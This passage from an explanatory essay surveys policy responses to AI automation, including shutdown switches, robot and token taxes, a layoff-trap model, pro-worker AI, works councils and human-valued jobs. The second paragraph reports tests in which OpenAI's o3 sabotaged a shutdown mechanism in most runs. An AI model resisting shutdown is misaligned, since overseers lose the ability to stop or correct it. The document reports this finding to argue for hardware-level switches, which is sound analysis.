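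Trammell and Ho warn of "immense risks" if destruction devices reached critical infrastructure. A strike at a water company ends when the staff come back, but a wrecked pumping station might take a year to replace. Hackers who found one flaw could trigger every device at once. Rich people could buy up the right to use the devices, and a government could arrest anyone who used one. Devices that only paused machines, and were kept out of hospitals and water supplies, would be much safer, but would put less pressure on the owners of everything else.

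AI systems might interfere with the switches too. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when asked to let "the machine", rather than "yourself", be shut down. A test on one computer is weak evidence about a factory, but it is a good reason to put the switch in the power supply, where software can't reach it.

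Dilution would also weaken the switches. If 30% of a country's machines had them and firms doubled the number of machines every year without adding switches, only about 1% would have them after five years. The government would have to require switches on new machines, which would give firms a reason to build their next data centre in a country without the rule.

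## Taxes on automation

Voters who want to slow automation could have their government make machines more expensive to use. Nearly a decade ago Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, suggested a "robot tax", which according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) was meant to give society time to adjust and to raise money for retraining. Current American proposals include charges on companies' AI use and changes to a tax code that may favour machines over workers.

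It is hard for a single tax to both raise money and slow automation. Suppose a country charges £10,000 a year for each factory robot. If factories still run 5,000 robots despite the tax, the government collects £50 million a year but saves no jobs. If every factory goes back to human workers, the tax saves the jobs but raises no money.

### Replacing the revenue from wages

Most rich countries tax work more heavily than capital. A country that taxes income from work at 35% and income from capital at 20% would collect 29% of national income if the labour share were 60%. If automation cut the labour share to 55%, the country would collect 28.25% at the same tax rates.

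In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), Bastani, Graetz and colleagues estimated how automation would affect public budgets in the European Union. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in private firms and 2.5% in public services, and output grows by 12%. Tax revenue grows more slowly, but public services do not shrink as a share of the economy, because wages rise and people want more health care and education as they get richer. The budget deficit therefore grows by nearly 1% of output. The effect is over three times as large in Slovakia and Greece as in Luxembourg and the Netherlands, mainly because the gap between taxes on work and taxes on capital differs between countries.

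If governments froze the real level of public services, the deficit would shrink by about 1.5% of output. Alternatively, services could grow by 7.3% without straining the budget, though people would want them to grow by 11.3%. But if foreigners owned the new machines, the budget would worsen even with frozen services, because much of the income would leave the country untaxed. These estimates assume that displaced workers find other jobs, and mass unemployment would cost governments far more.

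Higher tax rates on work can't solve the problem for long. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most a government could raise from labour taxes falls towards zero as the labour share does. Their formula, which *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, takes as a starting point, is

highest labour-tax revenue as a share of GDP = labour share / (1 + ε × labour share)

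where ε measures how strongly people change their working hours when their take-home pay changes. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of GDP with a labour share of 60%, 18% with a labour share of 20%, and about 1% with a labour share of 1%. Few governments would want to get near it, since reaching the 46% would take a tax rate of 77%.

### Taxing spending, profits and AI use

Korinek and Lockwood expect two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still buy most of what the economy produces. Governments would then rely mainly on consumption taxes, which people pay whether their money comes from wages, dividends or an inheritance. Poor families spend nearly everything they earn, so a flat consumption tax takes a larger share of their income than of richer families'. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government offsets this by paying the revenue back to everyone in equal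 sums.

A token tax can work as a consumption tax. AI systems read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and developers often charge by the token. Korinek and Lockwood would tax only final use, such as a family's use of an AI tutor. If a bakery also paid the tax on its AI bookkeeper, it might switch to a more expensive way of keeping its accounts, and customers would pay for the waste through higher bread prices. Korinek and Lockwood would likewise tax a household's robot cleaner but not a factory's welding arm.

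A fixed tax per token would take up a larger share of the price if tokens became cheaper. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $10, but would double a price of $1. A percentage tax would avoid this, and would be an ordinary sales tax on AI services. People who run an open-weight model on their own computer buy no tokens, so they would pay no tax.

Taxes on capital also need careful design. Suppose a £100,000 robot earns its owner £12,000 a year, and other investments would have earned £5,000. Economists call the extra £7,000 a rent, a return beyond what was needed to make the investment worthwhile. A government could take most of the £7,000 and the owner would still buy the robot. A 60% tax on the full £12,000 would leave her with £4,800, so she would put her money elsewhere. In practice, tax offices struggle to tell rents from ordinary returns, because a high return may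 only reward an investor for taking a risk.

In the later stage, AI systems would use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption, so consumption taxes would miss this activity. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting, because taking more now feeds people today but slows the growth of what they can take later. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. On $100 trillion of capital, that would be $4 trillion a year. The calculation assumes that a government can collect from AI systems that dominate the economy, which owners in the same position might be unable to do.

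Korinek and Lockwood's analysis leaves aside taxes meant to change what firms do. According to the Brookings page *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

### When economists would tax robots

The usual advice is not to tax robots. If robots build a car for £1,000 less than workers can, the country gains most by using the robots and sharing the £1,000. This advice assumes a government can find the people who lost out and compensate them cheaply.

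In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that a government that can't set income taxes by occupation should tax robots while people trained for routine jobs are still working and can't move to other occupations, because the tax supports their wages. As these workers retire, the best tax falls to zero, since younger people choose their occupations knowing what robots can do. That reasoning fails if machines do nearly everything, because younger people would have no safe occupation to choose.

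Costinot and Werning (2023) also justify a robot tax by its effect on inequality, but estimate it at only 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value and find that the best rate may fall as automation spreads. Researchers disagree about when to introduce such taxes. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, cite Thümmel's conclusion that governments should subsidise robots while they are rare and tax them once they become cheap. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, would start taxing AI when office workers begin to consider manual jobs.

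### The layoff trap

The argument in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) leads to a much larger tax, and it would hold even if nobody cared about workers. A firm's workers are also customers of other firms, so dismissing them has an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the decision maker.

In their model, N identical firms sell the same product, and each begins with one worker per task. A worker costs w and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. A dismissed worker recovers a fraction η of the old wage from a new job or benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the firms' product. Each automated task therefore costs the firms, taken together,

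ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

in lost sales. The firms share the market equally, so the one that automates loses only ℓ/N. Each further task is harder to hand to AI, and this extra cost is k × a, where a is the share of tasks the firm has already automated. A firm stops when the next task no longer pays:

s − ℓ/N − k × a = 0, so a = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and stop at (s − ℓ)/k.

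Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3, λ is 0.5, η is 0.3, k is 1 and there are 10 firms. Then s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35. Each firm automates 0.7 − 0.035 = 66.5% of its tasks, although all the firms would earn the most if each automated 35%. Compared with no automation, profit rises by 0.061 per job at 35%, but by only 0.012 at 66.5%. A firm that stopped at 35% alone would earn 0.038 less per job than with no automation, because its rivals' layoffs would still reduce its sales while it saved less on wages. Each firm therefore has no reason to stop at 35%, even though it can foresee the result.

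A tax equal to the harm each firm causes the others, ℓ × (1 − 1/N), closes the gap. In this example the tax is 0.315 per task, which brings each firm back to 35% (0.7 − 0.315 − 0.035 = 0.35). The table applies the model's formulas to other policies.

| Policy | Share of tasks each firm automates |
|---|---|
| None | 66.5% |
| Universal basic income | 66.5% |
| Tax of 25% on profits | 66.5% |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 65.5% |
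| Workers receive all profits | 63.6% |
| Nine of the ten firms agree a limit | 38.5%, and 66.5% at the tenth |
| Tax of 0.315 per automated task | 35.0% |

A UBI brings the firms more customers, but it doesn't affect whether a firm automates its next task because the gain is the same either way. A profit tax doesn't affect the decision either. If automating a task adds £100 to profit before tax, it still adds £75 after tax. Profit-sharing helps a little because workers spend some of the money on the product, but they buy mostly from rival firms. An agreement to limit automation would work if all ten firms kept to it, but each would gain by cheating and could hide how much it had automated.

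Retraining could close the gap if it let displaced workers earn as much as before. If it moved them to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and a subsidy would be the right policy.

Better AI makes the trap worse in this model. Firms whose machines also produce more can take customers from their rivals, so they automate faster, but the gains cancel out when all firms do this.

The tax could also provide displaced workers with some income. It collects 31.5% of each replaced worker's wage, or $12,600 a year for someone who earned $40,000. Paying them that money would restore some of their spending, which reduces the harm and therefore the right tax. Under the model's formulas, the tax and the payment would both settle at about $8,700 a year for that worker. If the government returned the revenue to firms instead, the firms would earn their full joint profit and the workers would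 get nothing.

### Where the layoff argument is weakest

In the basic model, firms always sell their whole output, because the price falls when demand drops. People who still have money therefore get the same goods for less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure profits and wages in money, and accept that this understates what people can consume when AI raises output. Cheaper goods would offset part of the loss even if AI did not raise output.

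The model also covers only one sector and leaves out money that flows elsewhere. In the basic version, owners spend nothing on the product, and the income of AI suppliers is not spent anywhere. In a whole economy, a shareholder who buys a boat creates work at a boatyard, and her savings may pay for a new data centre. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that modelling one sector understates the problem, because layoffs in other sectors also reduce its sales. That is true, but their reply omits the spending in those sectors that higher profits would fund.

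The model also covers the case where owners spend part of their profits on the sector's goods. If owners in the example spent half, as workers do with their wages, firms would still automate 63.6% of tasks. The gap closes only if owners spend all their profits on the sector's goods. The result is therefore fairly robust within the sector, but the claim that the same effect would drag down a whole economy needs a further reason why owners' money would stay unspent. The model also leaves out central banks, which can cut interest rates when spending is weak.

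Real firms differ in size. By the same logic, a firm with 60% of the market already bears 60% of the harm it causes and should pay a tax of 0.14 per task, while a firm with 2% should pay 0.343. Few politicians would want to tax a small firm at more than twice the rate of its largest competitor.

The right tax rate also depends on how much of their wages displaced workers recover, which nobody knows in advance. If they recovered 70% instead of 30%, firms would automate 68.5% of tasks without a tax, although 55% would be best for the firms jointly. A tax of 0.315, set on the assumption of 30% recovery, would cut automation to 37%, which is further from the best level than having no tax. The tax should shrink as people find new jobs, so governments would have to keep measuring how much workers recover.

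Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for an unusual pattern in which profits fall even as firms make mass layoffs and their costs drop. They accept that workers have not yet been displaced quickly enough to test this, and they describe a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way.

### A model in which stopping automation makes people poorer

The layoff model leaves out saving and investment, which are central to Bayraktar's (2026) *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*. Households in his model differ in skill and wealth, save by owning capital, and can't insure themselves against their skills losing value. He compares long-run outcomes under two sets of assumptions.

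| Scenario | Consumption with automation | Consumption without | Capital with automation | Capital without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong productivity gains | 1.474 | 1.246 | 4.144 | 2.540 |
| Heavy losses for exposed workers | 0.609 | 1.246 | 2.036 | 2.540 |

In the optimistic scenario, a tax high enough to end automation would cut total consumption by about 15% and the capital stock by 39%. Yet low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17% less with automation than without it (0.702 versus 0.844), because they own too little capital to share in the gains. In the pessimistic scenario, ending automation would double consumption.

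Bayraktar chose many of the assumptions himself, including how quickly automation makes old machines obsolete. The results depend heavily on his assumption that automation hinders low-skilled people from moving into skilled work. If it helped them instead, consumption in the pessimistic scenario would be 1.162 with the same amount of automation. He places the United States near the boundary between the scenarios, but he assumed the wage figures, and small changes to them can put it in the other scenario. He also compares only the end points, so the model does not show how people would fare between them.

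His results also show the conflict between protecting jobs and raising revenue. In the pessimistic scenario, a tax of 0.10 lowers his index of automation from 0.526 to 0.393 and raises revenue of 0.039. Doubling the tax lowers the index to 0.284 and raises 0.057. A tax of 0.589 stops automation and therefore raises nothing. A country that used the tax to fund basic incomes would therefore have a reason to keep it too low to protect many jobs.

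### What real taxes and subsidies have done

American employers can immediately deduct the full cost of a robot from their taxable profit, as they can with wages, but wages are also subject to payroll and income tax. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) put the effective tax on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%, and the tax on equipment and software at about 5% after a tax cut in 2017. Using a model, they estimated that better-balanced taxes would raise employment by about 4%, but the evidence from actual tax breaks is less clear.

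When the United States let manufacturers deduct the cost of equipment sooner, the plants that benefited most bought more machinery and also hired more workers, according to Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021) in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*. Cheaper machines lowered costs enough for the plants to expand, although wages did not rise. This is good evidence that subsidies for machines don't always destroy jobs. The result may not apply to AI systems, though, because they may not need people to run them as those machines did.

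Lower taxes on work have also created jobs. Sweden cut the payroll tax for workers aged 26 or under from 31% to 15%, and Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019) found that youth employment rose by two to three percentage points. Employers there wanted young workers at a lower price, but a tax cut can't make a person cheaper than a machine that costs a tenth of her wage.

South Korea came closest to a robot tax in 2018, when it reduced a tax credit for automation equipment. South Korean factories still have far more robots per worker than Chinese factories, but they might have bought even more if the credit had stayed the same.

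An automation tax would be about as easy to withdraw as these measures. It would give voters some control over the speed of automation, but not over what the machines make. If only one country adopted the tax, firms might also respond by automating abroad.

### What counts as an automated task

A tax office would have to define a task before it could tax one. Suppose a hospital buys software that writes up patients' notes, so each nurse sees two more patients a day. The hospital dismisses nobody, but next year it hires four fewer nurses than planned. This could count as automating the work of four nurses or as helping the rest do their jobs better. A new firm that starts with machines and no staff has never replaced anyone, yet it may take the business of a firm that employed hundreds.

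Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think payroll records, compulsory reports and audits of what firms buy would give a good enough estimate of automation. But companies would have a strong incentive to make those records uninformative. For example, a company could dismiss its accountants and buy bookkeeping from an outside firm that uses AI, and the tax office would have to work out which of the two had automated anything.

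Syed and colleagues propose much closer monitoring. Each AI agent or robot above a certain size would have a digital record of its owner, location and output. A ledger would estimate how much people, software, robots and data each contributed to a piece of work. Firms that replaced staff would pay more tax than firms that trained them. The owner would owe the tax, so the law would not have to treat the machine as a person. Nobody has tested the system in a real economy.

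Credit for work done jointly by people and machines can be hard to divide. Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic program can find a certain tumour only by working together. Without either one, there is no diagnosis, so each seems to deserve all the credit. One method Syed and colleagues suggest, the Shapley value, averages what each adds over every order in which the two could have joined the work, and gives each half. This is a reasonable way to share credit, but it doesn't show whether the program replaced a second doctor.

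Some taxes don't require officials to decide whether a machine replaces workers or helps them. Bayraktar suggests a surcharge on unusually high profits from AI at large firms, which would fund payments to poorer workers in exposed occupations. Officials would only have to compare a firm's profits with a benchmark, though in the layoff model a true profit tax does not slow automation. A tax on robots or computing is also easy to measure, but a firm pays the same whether the machine replaces a nurse or helps her. The revenue from any of these taxes could pay for stronger regulators, an option considered in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

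A government could also pay firms for the work that people still do. In the layoff example, a subsidy of 0.315 for each human task affects a firm's choice the same way as the tax, because the firm loses the subsidy if it automates the task. Officials would need only wage records, which they already collect, and a new firm with no staff would receive nothing. For a company with 1,000 jobs at $40,000 each, the tax would raise about $4.4 million a year, while the subsidy would cost about $8.2 million.

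## Industry designed around people

Human-oriented industry means production organised so that people keep useful, valued and influential roles. Paying firms for the tasks people still do would keep more people in work, but it would not make them more important to production. Some proposals would steer engineers towards AI that makes workers' skills worth more. Others would give workers a legal say in how their employer automates, or direct more spending to work that customers want a person to do, such as care, teaching and live performance.

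### Steering what engineers build

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether it could pass for a person in written conversation. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks AI researchers have focused too much on imitating people. In *The Turing Trap* (2022) he argues that a machine that copies a worker takes away her bargaining power along with her job, while one that does what she cannot makes her more useful. Copying workers also limits how much richer a society can get. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of his day, the Greeks would have had plenty of pots and olive oil without working, but no vaccines. Managers still tend to choose machines that copy workers, partly because fitting a machine into an existing job is easier than inventing a new way of working.

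Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask in *Steering Technological Progress* when a government should push firms towards technology that benefits workers, even if it produces less. Suppose a country has 90 workers and 10 owners and can develop one of two technologies. Technology A produces 100 units, of which the workers get 60. Technology B produces 98, of which they get 65. Firms would choose A. If the government could move money at no cost, it would also choose A and transfer 5 units to the workers. The workers would then have as much as under B, and the owners would have 35 units instead of 33.

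In practice, taxes and benefits waste some of the money. If half of it is lost, giving the workers 5 units costs the owners 10, which leaves the owners with 30. The workers get 65 either way, but the owners get 33 under B. Steering is therefore most valuable where the safety net is inefficient.

The value of steering declines once machines become productive enough. Suppose A now produces 1,000 units and gives the workers 10, while B produces 600 and gives them 30. Even if half of what the government takes from the owners is lost in the transfer, it can choose A, raise the workers to 30 and leave the owners with 950, compared with 570 under B. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that beyond some threshold governments should rely more on redistribution, and that innovation should aim to improve people's lives rather than their output. By their analysis, steering is mainly a policy for the period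 before machines do most of the work.

It is also hard to tell which technologies help workers. A navigation system lets people who don't know a city drive for a living, and a self-driving car replaces them, but most cases are less clear. Korinek and Stiglitz's 2021 draft of *Steering Technological Progress* shows that making machines more productive can raise wages more than making workers more productive. A bakery needs fewer bakers if they get faster but its ovens stay the same, while better ovens let it use more of the bakers' time. Either improvement can eliminate jobs if people don't buy much more bread when it gets cheaper.

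### What counts as pro-worker AI

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, want more AI that makes human expertise valuable. They imagine three tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay in the United States is $79,000. One guides an untrained person through every repair, so airlines no longer have to pay for a mechanic's knowledge. Another helps qualified mechanics diagnose rare faults and learn faster, though it also lets beginners compete with experienced colleagues. The third retrains mechanics to service spacecraft, a new field where they would undercut few existing workers.

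Acemoglu and colleagues compare five kinds of technology and count only the kind that creates new tasks as unambiguously pro-worker. Fibre-optic cabling gave electricians work that needed new skills, while a robot that laid the cable would make those skills worthless. An electric wire stripper could help or hurt electricians, because it speeds up their work but may lower its price. According to one estimate that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. Since 1980, however, much of the new work has gone to graduates, while machines have taken jobs mostly from factory and office workers without degrees.

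Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why firms hold back from pro-worker tools, even useful ones. A manager may prefer a machine that weakens a union, even when a tool for the union's members would raise output more. AI developers already earn money from automation software, and many of them want to build AGI, which would leave little reason to help workers do their jobs. The nine policies they suggest include backing pro-worker tools in schools and hospitals, taxing hiring and software purchases equally, and giving workers legal protection when employers train AI on their expertise.

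Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, objects that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads it tends to make it worth less. Universal education took away the advantage that literate people once had, yet nobody calls it bad for workers. He adds that a tool's effects are hard to predict, and that the nine policies don't follow from a clearly identified market failure.

He is right about prediction. As ride-hailing apps spread, American taxi drivers' average earnings fell from 67% of the national average in 2000 to 55% in 2018, but many more people could become drivers. Still, governments already decide what software their schools and hospitals buy, and they can sensibly consider whether it makes teachers and nurses more useful.

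### Experiments with less skilled workers

In several experiments, AI helped the weakest workers most. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang asked 453 graduates in professional jobs to write things like press releases and short reports. Those who could use ChatGPT took 40% less time, evaluators rated their work 18% better, and the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to management consultants. On tasks that suited the AI, quality rose by 43% among consultants who started below average and by 17% among the others. On a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

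Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found a similar pattern in a real workplace, where they followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents solved 15% more problems an hour on average and the less skilled ones about 30% more, while the best agents hardly gained. The assistant was trained on the best agents' conversations, and its suggestions passed their habits on to beginners. Acemoglu and colleagues think workers should have more legal protection when AI is trained on their work in this way.

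Newer studies have partly confirmed these results. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues found that software developers at three companies completed 26% more tasks with an AI assistant, and that less experienced developers gained most. OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health compared almost 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi and found that clinicians whose software warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. Patients' recovery did not clearly differ, and OpenAI had an interest in the result.

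Less skilled people don't always gain from AI, though. When Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser, the average effect was about zero. Those who had been doing well gained about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, perhaps because they asked for help with harder problems. In 2025 the research organisation METR found that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. A follow-up in early 2026 suggested a speed-up for the same group, but the estimate was very uncertain, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

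A tool that helps a beginner may also stop her from learning. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. In Poland, doctors who had grown used to AI during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22% of the patients they examined without it, down from 28% before they started using it. That study compared two periods, so other changes may have contributed.

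AI can clearly help less skilled people do particular jobs better, but there is little sign so far that it raises their incomes. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%. Workers who used AI saved only about 3% of their time.

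### A legal say in how firms automate

Similar software can help workers or control them. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an AI assistant for cleaners at an American social enterprise that employs disabled people. The assistant suggests products for difficult stains and repeats instructions when needed. Amazon, by contrast, uses an app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the technology in the two cases differs very little. In Colombia, a large call-centre company has used AI to watch staff through cameras in their homes and send managers pictures of people who ate at their desks or looked at their phones.

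Workers can influence such choices if the law gives them a say, as it does in Germany under a system called co-determination. Staff at any German workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff, and since 2021 the council can call in an AI expert at the employer's expense. In companies with more than 500 employees, workers also elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints the top managers. In companies with more than 2,000, they elect half, but shareholders normally choose the chair, who can break a tie.

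Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied the effects of worker directors by comparing German companies founded shortly before and after a 1994 reform. The reform stopped requiring worker directors at newly founded stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept the rule for existing ones. Worker directors had no effect on wages or the labour share, although unions had expected higher pay. If anything, companies with worker directors invested more, which is evidence against owners' fear that worker directors would deter investment.

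Works councils seem to make more difference when robots arrive. Sebastian Findeisen, Wolfgang Dauth and Oliver Schlenker compared German plants that adopted robots and found that existing workers were less likely to leave plants with a works council. Older workers gained most. Plants with councils also bought better robots, trained their staff more and had faster productivity growth. They may differ from other plants in ways the researchers couldn't measure, but the results fit with wider evidence. Dauth and other co-authors found that robots reduced manufacturing jobs in Germany without raising total unemployment. Most existing workers kept their jobs, but fewer young people started in manufacturing. A works council can protect the workers who elect it, but it has less reason to protect young people who were never hired.

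Employers cannot easily withdraw these rights because they are law, but the rights depend on how many people a company employs. A company with 400 staff does not have to give workers any board seats, whether it automated down to that size or is an AI company that started there. The German board rules also count only employees in Germany, so a worker at a German company's factory in Poland has no vote on a decision to close it.

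In 2021 the European Commission promoted a broader version of the idea under the name Industry 5.0. The name followed "Industry 4.0", a German label for factories full of connected machines. The Commission also wanted industry to put workers' needs first, respect environmental limits and cope better with shocks. Industry 5.0 is a set of aims that the Commission uses in research programmes and expert groups. It does not give workers a vote or impose duties on companies, and there is little evidence that it has changed how factories treat people.

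Italy borrowed the "5.0" label in 2024 for Transition 5.0, which set aside about €6.3 billion in tax credits for new machines and software. To qualify, a company had to cut energy use by at least 3% across a production site or 5% in the process concerned. Staff training could count for up to a tenth of the investment, but because the main condition was saving energy, a robot that replaced ten people could qualify if it saved enough electricity. The EU's AI Act will have more force. When this part of the Act takes effect, employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI on them, but the Act will not require workers' consent.

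### Work that people want from a person

"Nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, might survive full automation because people want a human to do them. Korinek and Juelfs (2022) set out three conditions for this in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*: customers must be able to tell a person from a machine, still prefer the person when the machine is as good or better, and have enough income to pay.

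The first condition already looks doubtful for anything people receive through a screen. In a 2025 survey for the music service Deezer, 97% of listeners could not reliably tell fully AI-generated songs from human ones. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that people were worse than chance at identifying AI-written poems, and rated them higher than poems by famous poets. A reliable label would help, but sellers of cheap AI work would have a strong incentive to fake it. It is much easier to check that a person is doing the work when it is done in person, as with nurses and barbers.

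The evidence for the second condition is better. Across six experiments, C. Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar found that people valued art less when it was labeled as made by AI, even if they couldn't see a difference. Christoph Fuchs and colleagues found that shoppers would pay up to 17% more for things described as handmade, especially as gifts for people they loved. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the late 1990s, but audiences still watch people play.

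Swiss watchmaking shows how such a market can develop. Quartz watches were cheaper and more accurate, and employment in the Swiss industry fell from about 90,000 in 1970 to just over 30,000 by the mid-1980s. It later recovered to around 65,000, largely because buyers wanted mechanical watches as luxuries. Mechanical watches now make up about a third of Swiss watch exports by number and more than four fifths by value. However, buyers pay much of the price for status, and machines make many of the parts.

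Korinek and Juelfs's condition about income is the hardest to meet. Suppose people receive £60 billion a year from owning machines and spend 40% of their income on services from other people. The providers spend 40% of what they earn in the same way, so total income settles at

total income = income from machines / (1 − share spent on human services)

or £60 billion / 0.6 = £100 billion, of which £40 billion is wages. If firms reinvested most of their profits and people received only £6 billion from machines, wages would be £4 billion. Demand for human work can therefore spread income from machines around, but it can't replace it.

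It also matters who has the income. If five families owned all the machines, everyone else would have to earn a living by pleasing them. Jobs that people value do not necessarily pay well. The median American home-care aide earns about $35,000 a year, partly because many people can learn the work quickly. If millions of former accountants became carers, wages could fall.

### Whether people would remain useful partners

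All three designs depend on people adding something, even if it is only their presence. The danger with AI that helps workers is that it may be a step toward replacing them. For some years after computers overtook chess champions, a person and a computer working together could still beat a computer alone. Chess engines then improved until the human partner added little or nothing.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined results from 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. People added value mostly on tasks where they were better than the AI. Where the AI was better, people tended to worsen the results, for instance by overruling it when it was right. Current systems are far better than many of those in the experiments, so there may now be fewer tasks where people add value.

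Acemoglu and colleagues reply that a helper doesn't have to be as reliable as a replacement. A doctor can use a tool that is right most of the time because she can ignore its mistakes, whereas a machine that operates alone has to be right nearly always. They doubt that AGI is close, and think it foolish to plan only for its arrival. This is a good argument for building helpful tools now, but it doesn't protect workers if reliability keeps improving. Pro-worker AI could raise people's incomes and bargaining power for a decade and still fail the test of durability. Workers might use that decade to secure something more lasting, such as shares or a constitutional right to income.

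### Whether protected jobs would be worth having

A government could keep people in work by banning machines from some jobs or by creating new ones. Korinek and Juelfs show why this may be a mistake. Work uses up time that people could spend on something else, so in their model a job is worth doing only if a full year of it would produce more than

minimum output = v′(1) / u′(T − c₀)

where T is a person's income from other sources, c₀ is what she needs to survive, u′ is the value to her of a little more spending, and v′(1) is the value of the first bit of free time she gives up. Suppose that an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice as much to spare, and set v′(1) at 1. The minimum is then simply T − c₀. Someone who needs £8,000 and gets a basic income of £12,000 should work if she can produce more than £4,000 a year. With a basic income of £50,000, the figure is £42,000.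 Forcing her into a job that produces £10,000 would waste her time, unless she likes the job.

Many people value work for more than the pay. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues offered some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh paid work and gave others the same money without work. Work improved mental health much more than cash alone did, and about two thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay. The refugees had very little else to do, so the effect might be smaller for someone with a garden, friends and a comfortable income.

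The work has to seem worthwhile. Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec paid students less for each successive Lego figure they built. The students built about 11 each when the experimenters kept the figures, and about 7 when the experimenters took the figures apart in front of them.

An Austrian scheme has tested whether a government can create jobs that people find useful. From 2020 the public employment service offered every long-term unemployed resident of the town of Gramatneusiedl work, including gardening, carpentry and renovation. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had more secure incomes, more social contact and a stronger sense of purpose, though their physical health did not improve. The scheme was small, and most people in Austria still had ordinary jobs.

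Hertz would spend part of the gains from AI on care, education, the arts and local democracy, and warns against inventing pointless jobs. In Social Europe's *The Human Economy*, Marc Saxer, a German social democrat, proposes that the state act as employer of last resort and pay for useful work that markets reward badly. There is plenty of it, since many old people are lonely and many children need more help at school. But if the state pays everyone's wages, people depend on it much as they would with a basic income, although carers would still have some leverage because they could strike and their patients would be affected.

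Korinek and Juelfs accept that governments should encourage work when it benefits others, for instance by keeping society stable, or when people underestimate how much they need the routine it gives them. In the long run they expect societies to find better ways to provide these benefits. That may be too optimistic, since clubs, churches and volunteer groups already exist, yet many people who lose their jobs still become isolated.

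### Competing with fully automated firms

A firm that keeps its staff may lose customers to one that doesn't. If AI saves a fifth of the work at a company with 100 employees on 40-hour weeks, the company can dismiss 20 of them, or keep everyone and cut the week to 32 hours. If weekly pay stays the same, the shorter week leaves its wage bill 25% higher than that of a rival that chose dismissals. If other costs equal the original wage bill, its total costs are 11% higher.

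Shorter working weeks can offset part of their own cost. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues studied 141 organisations in six countries that cut working hours for six months without cutting pay. The 2,896 employees reported less burnout and better health, and most organisations kept the shorter week. The organisations had volunteered, so they probably expected shorter hours to suit them. Laws and union agreements that covered everyone have done less for employment. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz found that France's 1982 cut in the standard week from 40 hours to 39 made affected workers more likely to lose their jobs, because it raised hourly labour costs. Jennifer Hunt found that German unions' cuts in hours between 1984 and 1994 raised hourly pay but did not create jobs.

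This evidence is discouraging for anyone who wants shorter hours to save jobs, but it comes from economies where workers had not suddenly become much more productive. If AI saves a fifth of the work, a whole industry could agree to take the saving as free time, and no firm in the agreement would undercut another. The agreement would share the remaining work fairly, but it could not keep wages up for long if machines could do that work more cheaply too.

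Public services have more freedom because they don't have to beat a rival on price. Government insurance paid about $2.1 trillion of America's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Acemoglu and colleagues think governments could use this buying power to set goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers. They could pay more for treatment by nurse practitioners who use it, and run competitions between suppliers instead of specifying one product. Congress did something similar in 2009, when it offered money for electronic health records. About one American hospital in ten had them then, and nearly all did within a decade. But many doctors complained that the new systems meant more typing, so a government can get a technology adopted quickly without making it good for the people who use it.

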